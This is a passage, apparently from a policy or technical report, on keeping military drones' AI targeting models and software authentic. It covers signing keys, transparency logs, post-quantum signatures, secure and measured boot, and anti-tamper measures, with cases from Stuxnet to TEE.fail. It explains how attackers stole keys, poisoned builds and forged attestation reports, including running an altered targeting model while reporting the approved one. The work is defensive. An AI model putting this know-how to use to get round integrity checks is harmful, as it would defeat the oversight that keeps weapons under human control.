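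A transparency log is a list of signed releases that the operator can add to but can't remove entries from without being noticed. Sigstore runs a public one. The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure described earlier for checking part of a file, and each release ships with the sibling hashes that prove it is in the tree. For a log of 1,000 releases, the proof takes 10 hashes, or 320 bytes, and a drone can check it without a connection.

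If the customer's drones reject any release without such a proof, the supplier has to enter the special model in the log. An auditor who compares the log with the list of announced releases will find a hash that matches none of them. The supplier will then have to explain the entry, which may have an innocent reason, such as a target library made for that country.

A public log doesn't guarantee that every drone gets the same model, although Google states that such a log makes it impossible to show different users different models, "so any user would get the exact same model." The log reveals an extra release only if someone is watching, and it doesn't stop a drone from installing that release in the meantime. A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show one to the drones and the other to the auditors. To catch this, the drones and auditors have to compare root hashes, or the drones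 have to accept only roots signed by outside witnesses.

An armed force may not want a public log, because an enemy could use it to see when its drones get updates. It could instead keep a closed log that only the programme office, the testers and allied buyers can read. The entries need only contain hashes, so a buyer could confirm that every buyer received the same release without seeing the others' files. But fewer people can check a closed log, and one that only the supplier can read would be almost useless to a buyer.

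### Signatures for weapons with decades of service

A large enough quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures commonly used today. An enemy with such a computer could read the public key in a captured drone, calculate the private key and sign releases that every drone in the fleet would accept. Only small quantum computers exist so far, and NSA says it does not know when one that can break these signatures will arrive.

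Software updates can replace most of a weapon's cryptography over decades of service, but not a signature check fixed in its chip. NSA notes that the method of signing firmware (the low-level software that starts a device) is often "locked in for the life of a system", so it wants firmware signing to change before other uses of cryptography.

CNSA 2.0 is NSA's list of approved quantum-resistant methods. Stern (2026), in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, a talk by an NSA official, counted weapon systems among the national security systems it covers. New acquisitions must comply from 1 January 2027 unless NSA grants an exception. Equipment that cannot support the new methods must leave service by 31 December 2030, and the methods become mandatory by 31 December 2031. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gave the same 2027 and 2030 dates in October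 2026, the month NSA updated its guidance. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes NSA as asking developers to prefer the new methods for signing software and firmware by 2025 and to use nothing else by 2030.

The approved signature methods are LMS, XMSS and ML-DSA. LMS and XMSS depend only on hash functions. An LMS key is a set of one-time keys under a Merkle tree, and the root of the tree is the public key. A tree with 10 levels holds 1,024 one-time keys, enough to sign one release a month for 85 years. Using a one-time key twice can give an attacker enough information to forge a signature. A signing machine restored from last month's backup might reuse keys without anyone noticing. NSA therefore expects signers to keep the count of used keys in secure hardware and to prevent reuse when they make backups.

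ML-DSA does not require signers to keep count of the signatures they make with a key. NSA considers it reasonable for organisations that need many signatures or sign in many places, so it would suit commanders who sign a mission file for every flight.

ML-DSA depends on the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on this mathematics. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that a panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes used in the standards, the attack would take far more computing power than earlier attacks that were already impractical. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the machine needed would take more atoms than the observable universe contains.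 On 2 December, NSA urged owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and to put firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust first (MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists its requests).

The panel also encouraged designers to combine methods that rest on different mathematics. NSA's 2024 guidance had argued against requiring such hybrids, on the grounds that more products fail through implementation or configuration errors than through broken mathematics. That objection seems weaker for a drone's start-up check than for a communications network, where both ends must agree on a method. The drone would only have to check an LMS signature and an ML-DSA signature and reject the release if either failed.

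A drone that accepts either an old or a new signature gets no added protection from the new one, because an enemy with a quantum computer would forge the old kind. The programme therefore has to remove the old public key as well as add the new one. American programmes that adopt the OpenSSF software may also have to change its hash functions. Red Hat reported in April 2025 that the software supported SHA-256 and BLAKE2, whereas CNSA 2.0 calls for SHA-384 or SHA-512 in general use.

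### Who should hold the keys

A supplier with the only signing key could release a fix within hours of finding a fault. It could also field a model the government had not tested, or withhold updates during a payment dispute. Giving the key to the programme office keeps control with the government, but that office is responsible for meeting delivery dates and might sign an update before the tests are complete.

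If the test authority held the only signing key, untested weights would be unlikely to reach a drone. But testers would then decide which risks to accept in war, which is a job for the officials who approve the weapon. If an operational command held the key, it could sign an update overnight to counter an enemy's new camouflage, but it could also lower the confidence threshold just as quickly, without a legal review.

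It seems better for each party to sign only for what it can know, much as Uptane separates supplier, carmaker and Director. The supplier would sign to show that it made the build, and the test authority would sign the hash of the build it tested. The programme office would sign the release after the legal review. The drone would require all three signatures for any change to the weights, runtime code or target library. The command could use its own key to assign approved releases to particular drones and to sign mission files within the approved limits.

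A plain three-of-five count would not enforce this, because if three of the five key-holders worked for the supplier, the supplier could release any update it liked. The drone's rule has to name the offices whose signatures it requires. The root keys need the most care because their holders can change that rule. The factory puts the first public key into the chip, so the government has to settle who holds the matching private key before production begins.

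Commanders will probably ask for an emergency key that lets them install changes without the testers' approval. A thief would want that key more than any other, and units under pressure might start using it for routine changes. To limit the key's power, the drone could accept emergency changes only if they raise the confidence threshold or remove entries from the target library. Neither change can add a target, but either could get people killed if the drone then ignored a tank attacking the unit.

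## Stolen signing keys and poisoned build pipelines

A signature check accepts any file signed with the right key, so attackers often target the people and machines that prepare a release for signing. Most well-documented cases involve civilian software, although governments probably ordered several of the attacks.

### Stolen and leaked keys

Stuxnet was a malicious program that sabotaged industrial controllers, most likely in Iran. Its makers signed its drivers, low-level programs that Windows accepts more readily if a known company has signed them, with certificates belonging to two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. An earlier version without signed drivers had existed since at least June 2009. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* dates the Realtek-signed driver to 25 January 2010, nearly five months before the antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet on 17 June. By late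 September Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran.

How the attackers got the keys remains unclear. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) showed that JMicron had used the same certificate for its genuine drivers, and concluded that someone had stolen it. That rules out a lookalike certificate but not help from an insider. Both companies had offices in the same science park. *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, on the Russian security company Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, suggested that this could point to an insider, but also that malware might have stolen the certificates.

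Verisign, which had issued the certificates, revoked both in July. According to Securelist, this stopped the attackers from signing anything new, but Windows still loaded the drivers they had already signed. Blocking everything signed with JMicron's certificate would also have blocked harmless programs. Securelist had 124 of them on file, and had detected the malicious driver only twice.

Other keys became public through break-ins and carelessness. In April 2023 a ransomware group attacked the computer maker MSI and published 1.5 terabytes of its files. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, reported that the files included four private keys for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks a computer's firmware, and 27 keys for signing firmware images. The Boot Guard keys affected 116 MSI devices, and the image-signing keys affected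 57 products. Each computer's hardware permanently stores a hash of its Boot Guard key, so owners cannot easily switch to a new key. Some firmware released in 2025 still depended on leaked keys. That year the researchers also found two Boot Guard keys inside a firmware update for Clevo machines and traced them to 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices.

A PC's platform key is the master key that controls which other keys its start-up check accepts. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to computer makers, gave them test keys marked "DO NOT TRUST" and expected them to substitute their own, but many kept the test keys. *PKfail*, by the firmware security company Binarly, listed almost 900 affected devices, with firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024.

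Somebody had also published the private half of one test key on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, in a file protected by a four-character password. More than 200 device models used that key, according to a report quoted in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024). The report dates the leak to December 2022, but slides from LABScon (2024), a security conference, date it to January 2023. Binarly didn't notice the leak until 2024, when it was adding a feature to its scanning software. It found exposed machines but reported no attack that used the key.

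### A forged certificate

The makers of Flame, a spying program that collected data in countries including Iran and Israel, signed a fake Windows update without stealing Microsoft's key. They created two certificates with the same MD5 hash, got Microsoft to sign the harmless one, and used the other to sign the update. Marc Stevens, who had helped develop the MD5 attack described earlier, examined Flame at CWI, a Dutch research institute. He found that it used an unpublished variant of the attack, which suggests that its makers had skilled cryptographers.

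Kaspersky found Flame in May 2012 while investigating a different program that was deleting data in western Asia. It estimated that Flame had been in circulation since March 2010. According to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, the security company F-Secure had received samples in 2010 and 2011 but filed them without recognising the threat. The BBC reported that Flame had more than 600 specific targets (*Flame*). A mistake by the attackers later exposed data from one of their servers, which more than 5,000 infected machines had contacted in a week (Kaspersky's *New investigation points to three new Flame-related malicious programs*).

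Microsoft had known for years that MD5 was weak and was already moving new signatures to better hash functions, but one remaining use of MD5 let attackers forge a signature. More recently, Google researchers found that AMD processors checked updates to their internal instructions with an example key printed in a NIST publication. Matrosov and Pagani explain that the researchers could use this key to forge updates that the processors would accept.

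### Poisoned builds and update servers

SolarWinds sells network-management software called Orion. Intruders altered the build server that compiles Orion's source code into the program customers install, so that it added a backdoor during compilation. SolarWinds then signed the result and released it in ordinary updates between March and June 2020. The company told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The intruders then broke into a much smaller number, including nine US federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at FireEye itself.

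Between June and November 2018, attackers used update servers belonging to the computer maker ASUS to distribute an altered copy of its updating program that carried a genuine ASUS signature. Kaspersky found the altered program in January 2019. About 57,000 of Kaspersky's customers had installed it, and Kaspersky estimated the total at more than a million. The program looked for roughly 600 particular computers and did nothing further on any other machine, so a tester who tried it on an ordinary laptop would probably have seen nothing wrong.

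In a more recent case, attackers broke into the hosting provider of Notepad++, a popular text editor, and from June 2025 redirected update requests from selected users to their own server. Older versions of the editor did not check downloads strictly enough to reject the attackers' files. Suspicion grew that December, after several organisations traced intrusions to the editor, and the developer published an account in February 2026. There appear to have been few victims, though nobody has published a full count. The attackers did not need a stolen key or a poisoned build, and a proper signature check would have stopped them.

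### A malicious maintainer

XZ Utils is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Volunteers maintain it, and one who used the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021 and gradually gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published two releases with a hidden backdoor. Their signatures were genuine, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first release because remote logins on his test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. The releases had mainly reached test versions of Linux, and nobody knows how many computers ran them.

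### Attacks on military drone software

There is little public evidence of similar attacks on military systems. The closest case involves "1001", modified firmware that Russian volunteers supply for Chinese-made DJI drones used in Ukraine. It removes the manufacturer's flight limits and hides the drone from some detection equipment. Service centres install it from special laptops called terminals, which receive new versions from the developers' servers.

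In early July 2025, the developers of Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones announced that hackers had broken into the servers, put false messages on the terminals and shut the system down (The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*). The developers told operators to disconnect the terminals. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, estimated that each day of the pause would delay the conversion of 500 to 560 drones. He based this on the developers' figures, including a claimed total of 250,000 drones by the end of May, which outsiders can't verify.

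The break-in probably happened, since the developers had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. Their claim that the hackers left the firmware unchanged is less certain. According to Shakirov, the developers based it on their own check of firmware installed in the week before the attack. That check would miss an earlier change, and neither Shakirov nor The Record mentions an outside examination.

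In February 2024, an attack on a different Russian project, COS, left users unable to update their drone controllers. The Odessa Journal's *In Russia, there has been a massive failure* (2024) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence claimed responsibility. Shakirov notes that the volunteer IT Army of Ukraine also claimed the attack, and that the attackers apparently flooded the servers with traffic. Later in July 2025, hackers claimed to have prevented the Russian drone maker Gaskar from delivering thousands of drones. Gaskar said there had been only an attempted attack, and The Record could not verify the hackers' account.

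All three attacks reportedly disrupted supply, but there is no public evidence that any of them put altered software on a drone. The 1001 hackers may have come close to doing so, because they had reached the servers that supplied more than 400 service centres.

### Four defences and how they work

**Hardware security modules** are tamper-resistant devices that create a private key and keep it inside. To sign a release, the builder sends the release's hash to the module. The module checks that the request comes from an authorised account, then returns a signature. Binarly recommends these modules for platform keys.

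**Isolated builds** each run on a new machine that the build service creates from a fixed template. The service gives the machine the approved source code and compiler, blocks any other connection, and deletes the machine when the build finishes. It keeps the signing key on a separate system.

**Signed build provenance** is a record of where a program came from and how it was built. The SLSA framework grades these records. Level 1 requires a record to exist, level 2 requires the build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the build's scripts. Another system, in-toto, covers the whole chain of work. The project owner signs a list of the required steps and who may perform each one, and whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. A verifier can then confirm that the compiler received the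 same code that left review.

**Independent rebuilding** tests whether the source code produces the released program. Engineers keep the source code, compiler version and settings the same for every build, and remove details that vary between builds, such as the time and folder names. A second team then builds the program on machines that the first team does not control. If the two programs have different hashes, nobody signs a release until the teams find out why.

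The table applies these defences to the cases, and its answers are necessarily judgements. They are based on the assumption that a device, or the office that signs for it, would refuse software without a valid build record or a matching rebuild.

| Case | Hardware security module | Isolated build | Signed provenance | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet's certificates | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
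| Leaked platform key | Yes | No | No | No |
| Flame | No | No | Yes, if the record used a sound hash | Yes |
| SolarWinds | No | Probably | Doubtful | Yes |
| ASUS | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| XZ Utils | No | No | Only with a strict rule on sources | Only from the public source code |

A hardware security module would have kept the platform key off GitHub. It might not have protected Realtek and JMicron, because an insider, or malware on a connected computer, could have used the module to sign files. It would have made no difference at SolarWinds, because the company itself signed the poisoned program. Modules also cannot help manufacturers that ship a key marked "DO NOT TRUST". Those manufacturers need a factory test that rejects any device carrying a known test key.

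Once a thief has a platform key, build records and rebuilds offer little protection, because the thief can change what the computer accepts. Fewer keys are easier to guard, but each theft exposes more devices. Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 different platform keys in Lenovo's firmware and six in Acer's. A drone programme could use a separate key for each aircraft type, so that one theft would not expose every fleet.

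At SolarWinds, the compromised build server could have produced a false build record, with a valid signature, that listed the correct source code and the hash of the poisoned program. Running each build in a fresh, isolated environment would probably have removed the intruders' malware, unless they had also altered the template for that environment. An independent rebuild would have produced a program without the backdoor, and the mismatch would have exposed the attack. The ASUS attackers modified an old copy of the updating program, so they would have had no honest build record for it, and no build from ASUS's source code would have matched it.

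The XZ Utils backdoor is the hardest case. Jia Tan put part of it into the packaged releases but left that part out of the project's public source code. Two teams that built from the same package would have produced identical programs, both with the backdoor. A rule that accepted only builds from the public source code would have blocked the attack as Jia Tan carried it out. But Jia Tan could then have added the missing part to the public code, and someone would still have had to notice it there.

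Engineers can rebuild a drone's runtime code this way. Its weights are harder to rebuild because they come from a training run, which may not give identical numbers when a second team repeats it.

### The Pentagon's software instruction

American military policy now includes some of these defences. The Department of War's (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense) instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The instruction covers firmware, embedded software and national security systems, but excludes research projects and early prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use.

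All software on the department's networks and systems must have machine-readable evidence of its components, build integrity and security. Builders must use an automated process that protects the software from tampering and produces provenance records and cryptographic attestations. The armed services must treat their build pipelines as critical infrastructure. Under these rules, a supplier in SolarWinds' position would have to provide a build record, but a compromised build system could produce a false one.

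The instruction doesn't require independent rebuilding. Support for reproducible builds is only one of the factors officials must consider when they choose outside components, along with signatures on releases. For significant open-source components, they must also distinguish projects run by established foundations from those controlled by individuals or "small, unaudited groups". That might have drawn attention to the risk in XZ Utils, but it would not have revealed the backdoor. The instruction has no specific rule on where builders keep their signing keys, although key storage was the weakness behind the MSI and platform-key leaks. The chief information officer will set the formats for the evidence separately. Parts of the department can apply for exceptions, but the instruction gives no criteria for granting them.

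The evidence for each program includes a record of the AI models and versions used to write or test software. If someone later finds that one version of a coding model tends to introduce a particular flaw, a programme office could use these records to find the software it helped write. The instruction calls for versions but not hashes, so the record would not show whether a company hosting a model had altered it without changing the version name. Teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

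The build rules may not apply to a drone's weights. The instruction defines software as computer programs and related material such as source code and algorithms, without mentioning weights. A supplier could argue that it needs a build record for the runtime code but not for the recognition model. A separate rule requires teams to test every "AI-enabled capability" against performance benchmarks before deployment and to monitor it in use. A supplier's unapproved retrained model could meet those benchmarks as easily as the approved one.

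## Hardware roots of trust, start-up checks and anti-tamper protection

A drone can receive the approved release with valid signatures and still be running something else a month later. Someone who opens the aircraft in a depot can rewrite its memory chip without going through the update process. The drone's computer therefore has to check its files every time it starts.

### Why a program cannot check itself

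The chain of checks has to end in a hardware root of trust because an enemy could replace any program that checks the drone's files. An altered operating system could also defeat an intact checking program by supplying the approved weights for hashing and then loading different ones for the flight. The bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system, could in turn alter that system while loading it.

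The first program to run controls what every later program can see. For this reason, ND-ISAC's *NIST SP 800-147*, a defence-industry body's summary of American guidelines for PCs, calls malicious changes to the BIOS (a PC's start-up firmware) a significant threat. The drone therefore has to check each program before running it, starting from the root of trust in its chip.

### From power-on to weights

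When the crew connects the battery, the drone's processor runs its boot ROM, a program that the chip's manufacturer built permanently into the silicon. The boot ROM copies the bootloader from the memory chip into the processor and checks the bootloader's signature. To confirm that it has the right public key, the boot ROM compares the key's hash with one that the drone's maker recorded by burning out fuses in the processor.

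If the signature is valid, the bootloader starts and checks the operating system in the same way. The operating system then checks the inference program, which applies the model to each image. The inference program compares the weights, confidence threshold and target library with the signed manifest and loads them if they match. Commercial start-up checks often stop at the operating system, so the drone's designers may have to add the last two steps.

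These steps take little time on a small drone, which could hash a 50 MB weights file in about a quarter of a second. The inference program should copy the weights into working memory, then hash and use that same copy. If it hashed the stored file and then read it again to load the weights, someone could change the file in between.

A mistake in the boot ROM is permanent because the ROM cannot be rewritten. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. The flaw let anyone with physical access run unsigned software, and NVIDIA could not repair the chips already sold. NVIDIA had also used the Tegra X1 in a computer module it marketed for drones and robots.

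### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot does not start a program whose signature is invalid. Measured boot starts the program anyway, but first hashes it and stores the result in protected hardware. Someone can later compare the stored result with the reference values, which are the hashes of the approved versions.

Secure boot and measured boot catch different problems. If the rollback counter failed, secure boot would accept release 41 because the authority once signed it, whereas measured boot would record a hash that doesn't match release 42. But a drone with only measured boot could still take off with altered weights unless someone checked the record and acted on it. Weapons designers can use both, so that the drone refuses unsigned software and records which signed version it started.

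Many computers keep this record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a set of protected registers. A register starts at zero when the computer restarts. Software can't write a chosen value into it, and can only change it by this rule:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || H(component))

PCR stands for "platform configuration register", H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. The chip joins the old register value to the new component's hash, then hashes the result to get the new register value.

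In a simplified example of the rule, the bootloader's hash is 41, the operating system's is 17 and the weights' is 68. In place of a real hash function, H joins the register's current value to the new hash and takes the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00, so recording the bootloader gives 0041, which leaves 41. Recording the operating system gives 4117, which leaves 43. Recording the weights gives 4368, which leaves 03, so 03 is the reference value for an approved start-up.

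| What the computer loads | Hashes recorded | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Approved components in order | 41, 17, 68 | 41, 43, **03** |
| Operating system and weights swapped | 41, 68, 17 | 41, 94, **08** |
| Operating system not recorded | 41, 68 | 41, **94** |
| Altered weights | 41, 17, 69 | 41, 43, **04** |

The order matters because a later settings file can override an earlier one. The same two approved files could give a threshold of 0.90 in one order and 0.50 in the other.

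An altered operating system could report false hashes for everything it loads afterwards, but the bootloader has already recorded the altered system's own hash. If that hash is 20, the register holds 46 instead of 43. In the toy version, the altered system could still bring the register to the approved result of 03 by recording a false hash of 59 for the weights, because 4659 leaves a remainder of 03. With SHA-256, finding a value that does this would take about 2^256 attempts.

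The register holds only one value, so the computer also keeps an ordinary log of the individual hashes. Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation and see which component differed. If an intruder edits the log, the result no longer matches the register. Neither record covers changes to a program in memory after it starts.

### Sealing the weights

A TPM can also seal a key, which means releasing it only when the measurements in its registers match particular values. The programme office stores the weights on the drone in encrypted form. In the toy example, the TPM releases the decryption key only if the register holds 03 just before the weights are loaded.

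The operating system hashes the encrypted weights file and records the hash in the register before it requests the key. If the register then reads 03, the TPM releases the key and the operating system decrypts the weights. If anything has changed, the register holds a different value, so the TPM withholds the key and the weights stay unreadable.

Sealing protects the approved weights from altered software, but it doesn't stop altered software from running a different model that needs no key. Designers can close this gap by also sealing something the drone needs for its mission, such as the key to its encrypted radio link. A drone that started with the wrong software would then be cut off from its operator.

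Legitimate updates change the register too, so a careless update can lock a drone out of its weights. The authority can avoid this by sealing the key to any set of values it has signed, instead of to one fixed value, and signing the new values with each update. The drone needs a rollback counter here as well, or an old set of signed values would still release the key.

### Comparing the hardware

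The TPM is only one way to anchor these checks, and a drone may use several.

| Hardware | What it does at start-up | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Records hashes and releases sealed keys | Does not itself stop altered software from running |
| DICE | Gives different software different keys | Updates change the keys |
| Security processor | Checks software before the main processor runs it | A flaw in its own firmware undermines every check |
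| Programmable logic | Holds back the main processor while it checks the memory chip | Needs protection for its own design file |

A TPM is often a separate chip, which exposes its connection to the processor. In 2024 a security researcher who uses the name stacksmashing tapped that connection on a laptop and recovered the disk-encryption key in under a minute, using about $10 of equipment. Encrypting the connection, or building the TPM's functions into the processor, makes this attack much harder.

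DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, suits chips too small or cheap for a TPM. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret. At start-up, each stage calculates a secret for the next:

S_next = F(S_now, H(next program))

F is a one-way function, so nobody can compute the old secret from the new one. Each stage erases or locks its own secret before it starts the next program. An altered operating system therefore receives a different secret than the approved one would, and cannot decrypt the weights or sign as the approved system. This method needs no register or stored list of approved values.

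A security processor is a small computer inside the main chip, with its own firmware and memory. Programmable logic, usually a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), is a chip whose circuits an engineer defines by loading a design file. *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations*, a guide to PC firmware, explains that checks built into a processor's microcode cover only a limited part of the machine, so many customers add a separate logic chip.

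An FPGA can store a key in fuses or battery-powered memory and use it to decrypt and check its own design file. In 2020 German researchers broke this protection in a widely used family of FPGAs from the American company Xilinx. They could read and change the encrypted design files, and only new chips could fix the flaw.

One root of trust may not cover a whole drone. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* gives the example of a hard disk whose controller has its own processor and firmware, and so may need its own chain of checks. A drone's camera, radio and flight controller can also have separate processors. If someone altered the camera's firmware to blur out one type of vehicle, the main computer could pass every check and still fail to detect those vehicles.

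These protections all depend on the chips being genuine. A Pentagon instruction on "assured access to trusted microelectronics" sets policies for securing the supply chain, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Recovering after a failed check

A drone that refuses to start will not run altered software, but its crew cannot use it. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), from the American standards institute NIST, combines protection and detection with recovery for start-up firmware. Protection blocks unauthorised changes, detection finds those that get through, and recovery restores a sound version quickly and securely.

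On the drone, protection would include signature checks on updates and a lock on the part of memory that holds the bootloader. The hash comparison at start-up would provide detection. For recovery, the drone could keep a second copy of the approved release in memory that the main operating system cannot write to. If the main copy failed its check, the boot code would verify the second copy and restore from it.

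The spare copy needs the same checks as the main one. *Signed Recovery*, a guide to PC firmware, describes a signature check on the recovery image and warns that corrupted firmware could otherwise disable a machine permanently. The update process also has to replace the spare copy once the new release has passed its self-test. If the spare is still release 41 after the drone has moved to release 42, an enemy could damage the main copy on purpose to bring back the model that misses vehicles in snow.

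Regenscheid's guidance covers firmware, so a programme that follows it exactly could protect the start-up code but have no way to detect changes to the weights, threshold and target library, or to restore them.

### What American anti-tamper policy covers

Start-up checks depend on nobody getting inside the chip that performs them. Anti-tamper measures are meant to make such access difficult. The American directive governing these measures is the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), Directive 5200.47E. It was still in *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, in August 2026. Its latest change by then, in December 2020, only moved responsibility for the directive to the under secretary for research and engineering.

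The directive protects "critical program information", roughly the technology and data whose loss would most weaken a weapon. It requires measures in proportion to the harm a loss would cause and the system's likely exposure. The Air Force runs the policy for the whole department, and people outside a programme must evaluate its protections.

The directive mainly addresses the risk that a captor or foreign customer will take a weapon apart to copy it or find ways to defeat it. Its definition of anti-tamper includes preventing "alteration of a system", but only alteration "due to reverse engineering". According to AFA's *DoD Anti-Taper Executive Agent* (2024), the office in charge also aims to "stop the alteration of system capabilities".

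Protecting secrets and preventing alteration can require different measures. A technician who lowers the drone's confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 doesn't need to reverse-engineer anything, and the threshold may not count as critical program information. An enemy who reads the weights without changing them could use them to design camouflage, but the hashes on every other drone would still match. A programme could spend its whole anti-tamper budget on hiding the weights and leave the settings easy to change.

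Anti-tamper protection can conflict with verification. The United States reserves the right to build anti-tamper technology into weapons it exports, according to *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*, a notice from the Pentagon's arms-sales agency (DSCA). A sealed module that keeps a buyer from copying the technology may also keep the buyer from checking what the module runs.

### Coatings, meshes, sensors and key erasure

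The simplest physical measure is an opaque coating over a chip, which makes the chip hard to remove or dissect without destroying it. *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a review by the congressional watchdog GAO, gives coatings and encrypted software as examples of anti-tamper techniques and notes that programmes can combine them. It says these techniques are meant to delay or discourage exploitation and will not prevent it.

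A tamper mesh is a layer of fine conducting tracks wrapped around the protected circuit. A monitoring circuit measures the tracks continuously, and a drill or probe that cuts or bridges one changes the reading. Sensors can detect other signs of interference, such as light inside a closed case, an unusual voltage or extreme cold, which makes memory chips keep their contents for longer after losing power.

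An anti-tamper circuit usually responds to an alarm by erasing a key. Overwriting a large weights file could take more than a minute, and a captor could cut the power before it finished. If the weights are encrypted, the circuit only has to erase a 32-byte key, which takes a tiny fraction of a second and little energy.

Key erasure can also help detect tampering. If the monitoring circuit erases the drone's signing key along with the decryption key, the drone can no longer prove its identity to a remote verifier. If an enemy opened the case, changed the hardware and returned the drone to its depot, the drone would fail its next check.

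The mesh needs power even while the drone is in storage, so it usually has its own battery. A flat battery may look the same as an attack, and hard landings and desert heat could also set off false alarms. If one drone in 1,000 had a false alarm each month, a fleet of 100,000 would have 100 drones a month put out of service until technicians reloaded their keys. Each reload gives an insider an opportunity, because someone has to carry the keys to the drone.

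### What anti-tamper protection has cost

For its 2004 review, GAO collected information from 17 weapons programmes and studied six in depth. One programme estimated that anti-tamper protection had raised its total unit cost by $31 million, or 10%, and another said it needed a budget increase of $56 million, also 10%. A third signed a contract change worth $12.5 million, and its contractor estimated that each unit produced later would cost a further $3,372. An extra $3,372 might be a small addition to the price of a missile, but it is several times the price of many small attack drones.

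The protection could also damage the weapon. One programme applied a generic coating that made its system malfunction. It asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's fix melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating that worked. Another programme needed a technique that was still in development, so it got permission for American personnel to keep the equipment in a locked room overseas.

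GAO also found that officials disagreed about what needed protection. One programme manager listed 400 critical technologies, but an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. In another case, two services used the same technology and only one protected it at first. An enemy could have learned about both systems from the unprotected one.

Four years later, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) reported that the department still had no department-wide direction on how to apply the policy. The same technology could count as critical in one programme and not in another. GAO has since closed both of the review's recommendations as implemented, after the department began work on a manual and created guidelines and a two-day course for programme managers. A later GAO summary still called for measures of how effective and timely the anti-tamper process was.

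These findings are old, and GAO did not test whether the protections could withstand an attack. Still, the findings suggest that a programme should decide early which parts need protection. For the drone, those parts should include the components that enforce the approved baseline, such as the chip that holds the first public key, even if their designs are not secret.

### Captured drones

Iran captured an American RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone, in December 2011 and showed it largely intact on television. Iranian officials claimed to have taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. In February 2013 Iranian television broadcast footage that it said came from the drone. Outsiders do not know how much else Iran recovered or what protections the drone had, so the case gives little evidence about whether those protections worked.

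Captures in Ukraine have produced more detail, at least about hardware. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that the agency said could use AI to search for and select targets. It identified the drone's computer as a Chinese-made board with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module. From the module, investigators can determine which start-up protections were available, but not whether the Russian makers had turned them on or whether anyone could read the weights.

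Captors may also want to reuse a drone. In April 2025, Russian social media users reportedly complained that some captured Ukrainian drones contained malicious software that could damage a computer's USB port or block reprogramming. The reports are difficult to verify, but if they are accurate, the makers had found a cheap way to protect drones from tampering where a mesh would not be worth the cost.

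A captured drone could help an enemy attack the rest of the fleet. This is a more realistic danger than the enemy altering the drone and getting its owner to put it back into service, which seems to have no public precedent. If every drone has the same decryption key, extracting it once exposes the encrypted weights in all of them. If each drone has its own key, the captor still gets the weights from the drone it opened, but cannot use that drone's key to impersonate another.

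### Attacks on protected processors

The best public evidence about physical attacks comes from server processors. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell chips with a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep a program's data safe even from whoever controls the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts what it stores in memory and can sign a report of what it is running. An armed force might rely on these features for the targeting server at a command post.

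In 2025 two research teams attacked such processors on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. One attack, Battering RAM, used a $50 device that passed all the trust checks at start-up and later let an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory, according to The Hacker News. The other, WireTap, could expose Intel's attestation keys, which sign the reports. Intel replied that its protection did not cover physical attacks of this kind and that it would not issue a formal vulnerability notice. It said a feature on some newer processors could add protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

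The WireTap researchers then extended their work to newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier published estimate of $170,000 for similar equipment. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and signing keys from a protected program on an AMD machine.

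The stolen Intel keys let the researchers sign false reports that looked genuine. They also ran AI workloads without protection while passing NVIDIA's check. An enemy who did the same at a command post could run an altered targeting model and send headquarters a genuine-looking report that the approved model was running. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory.

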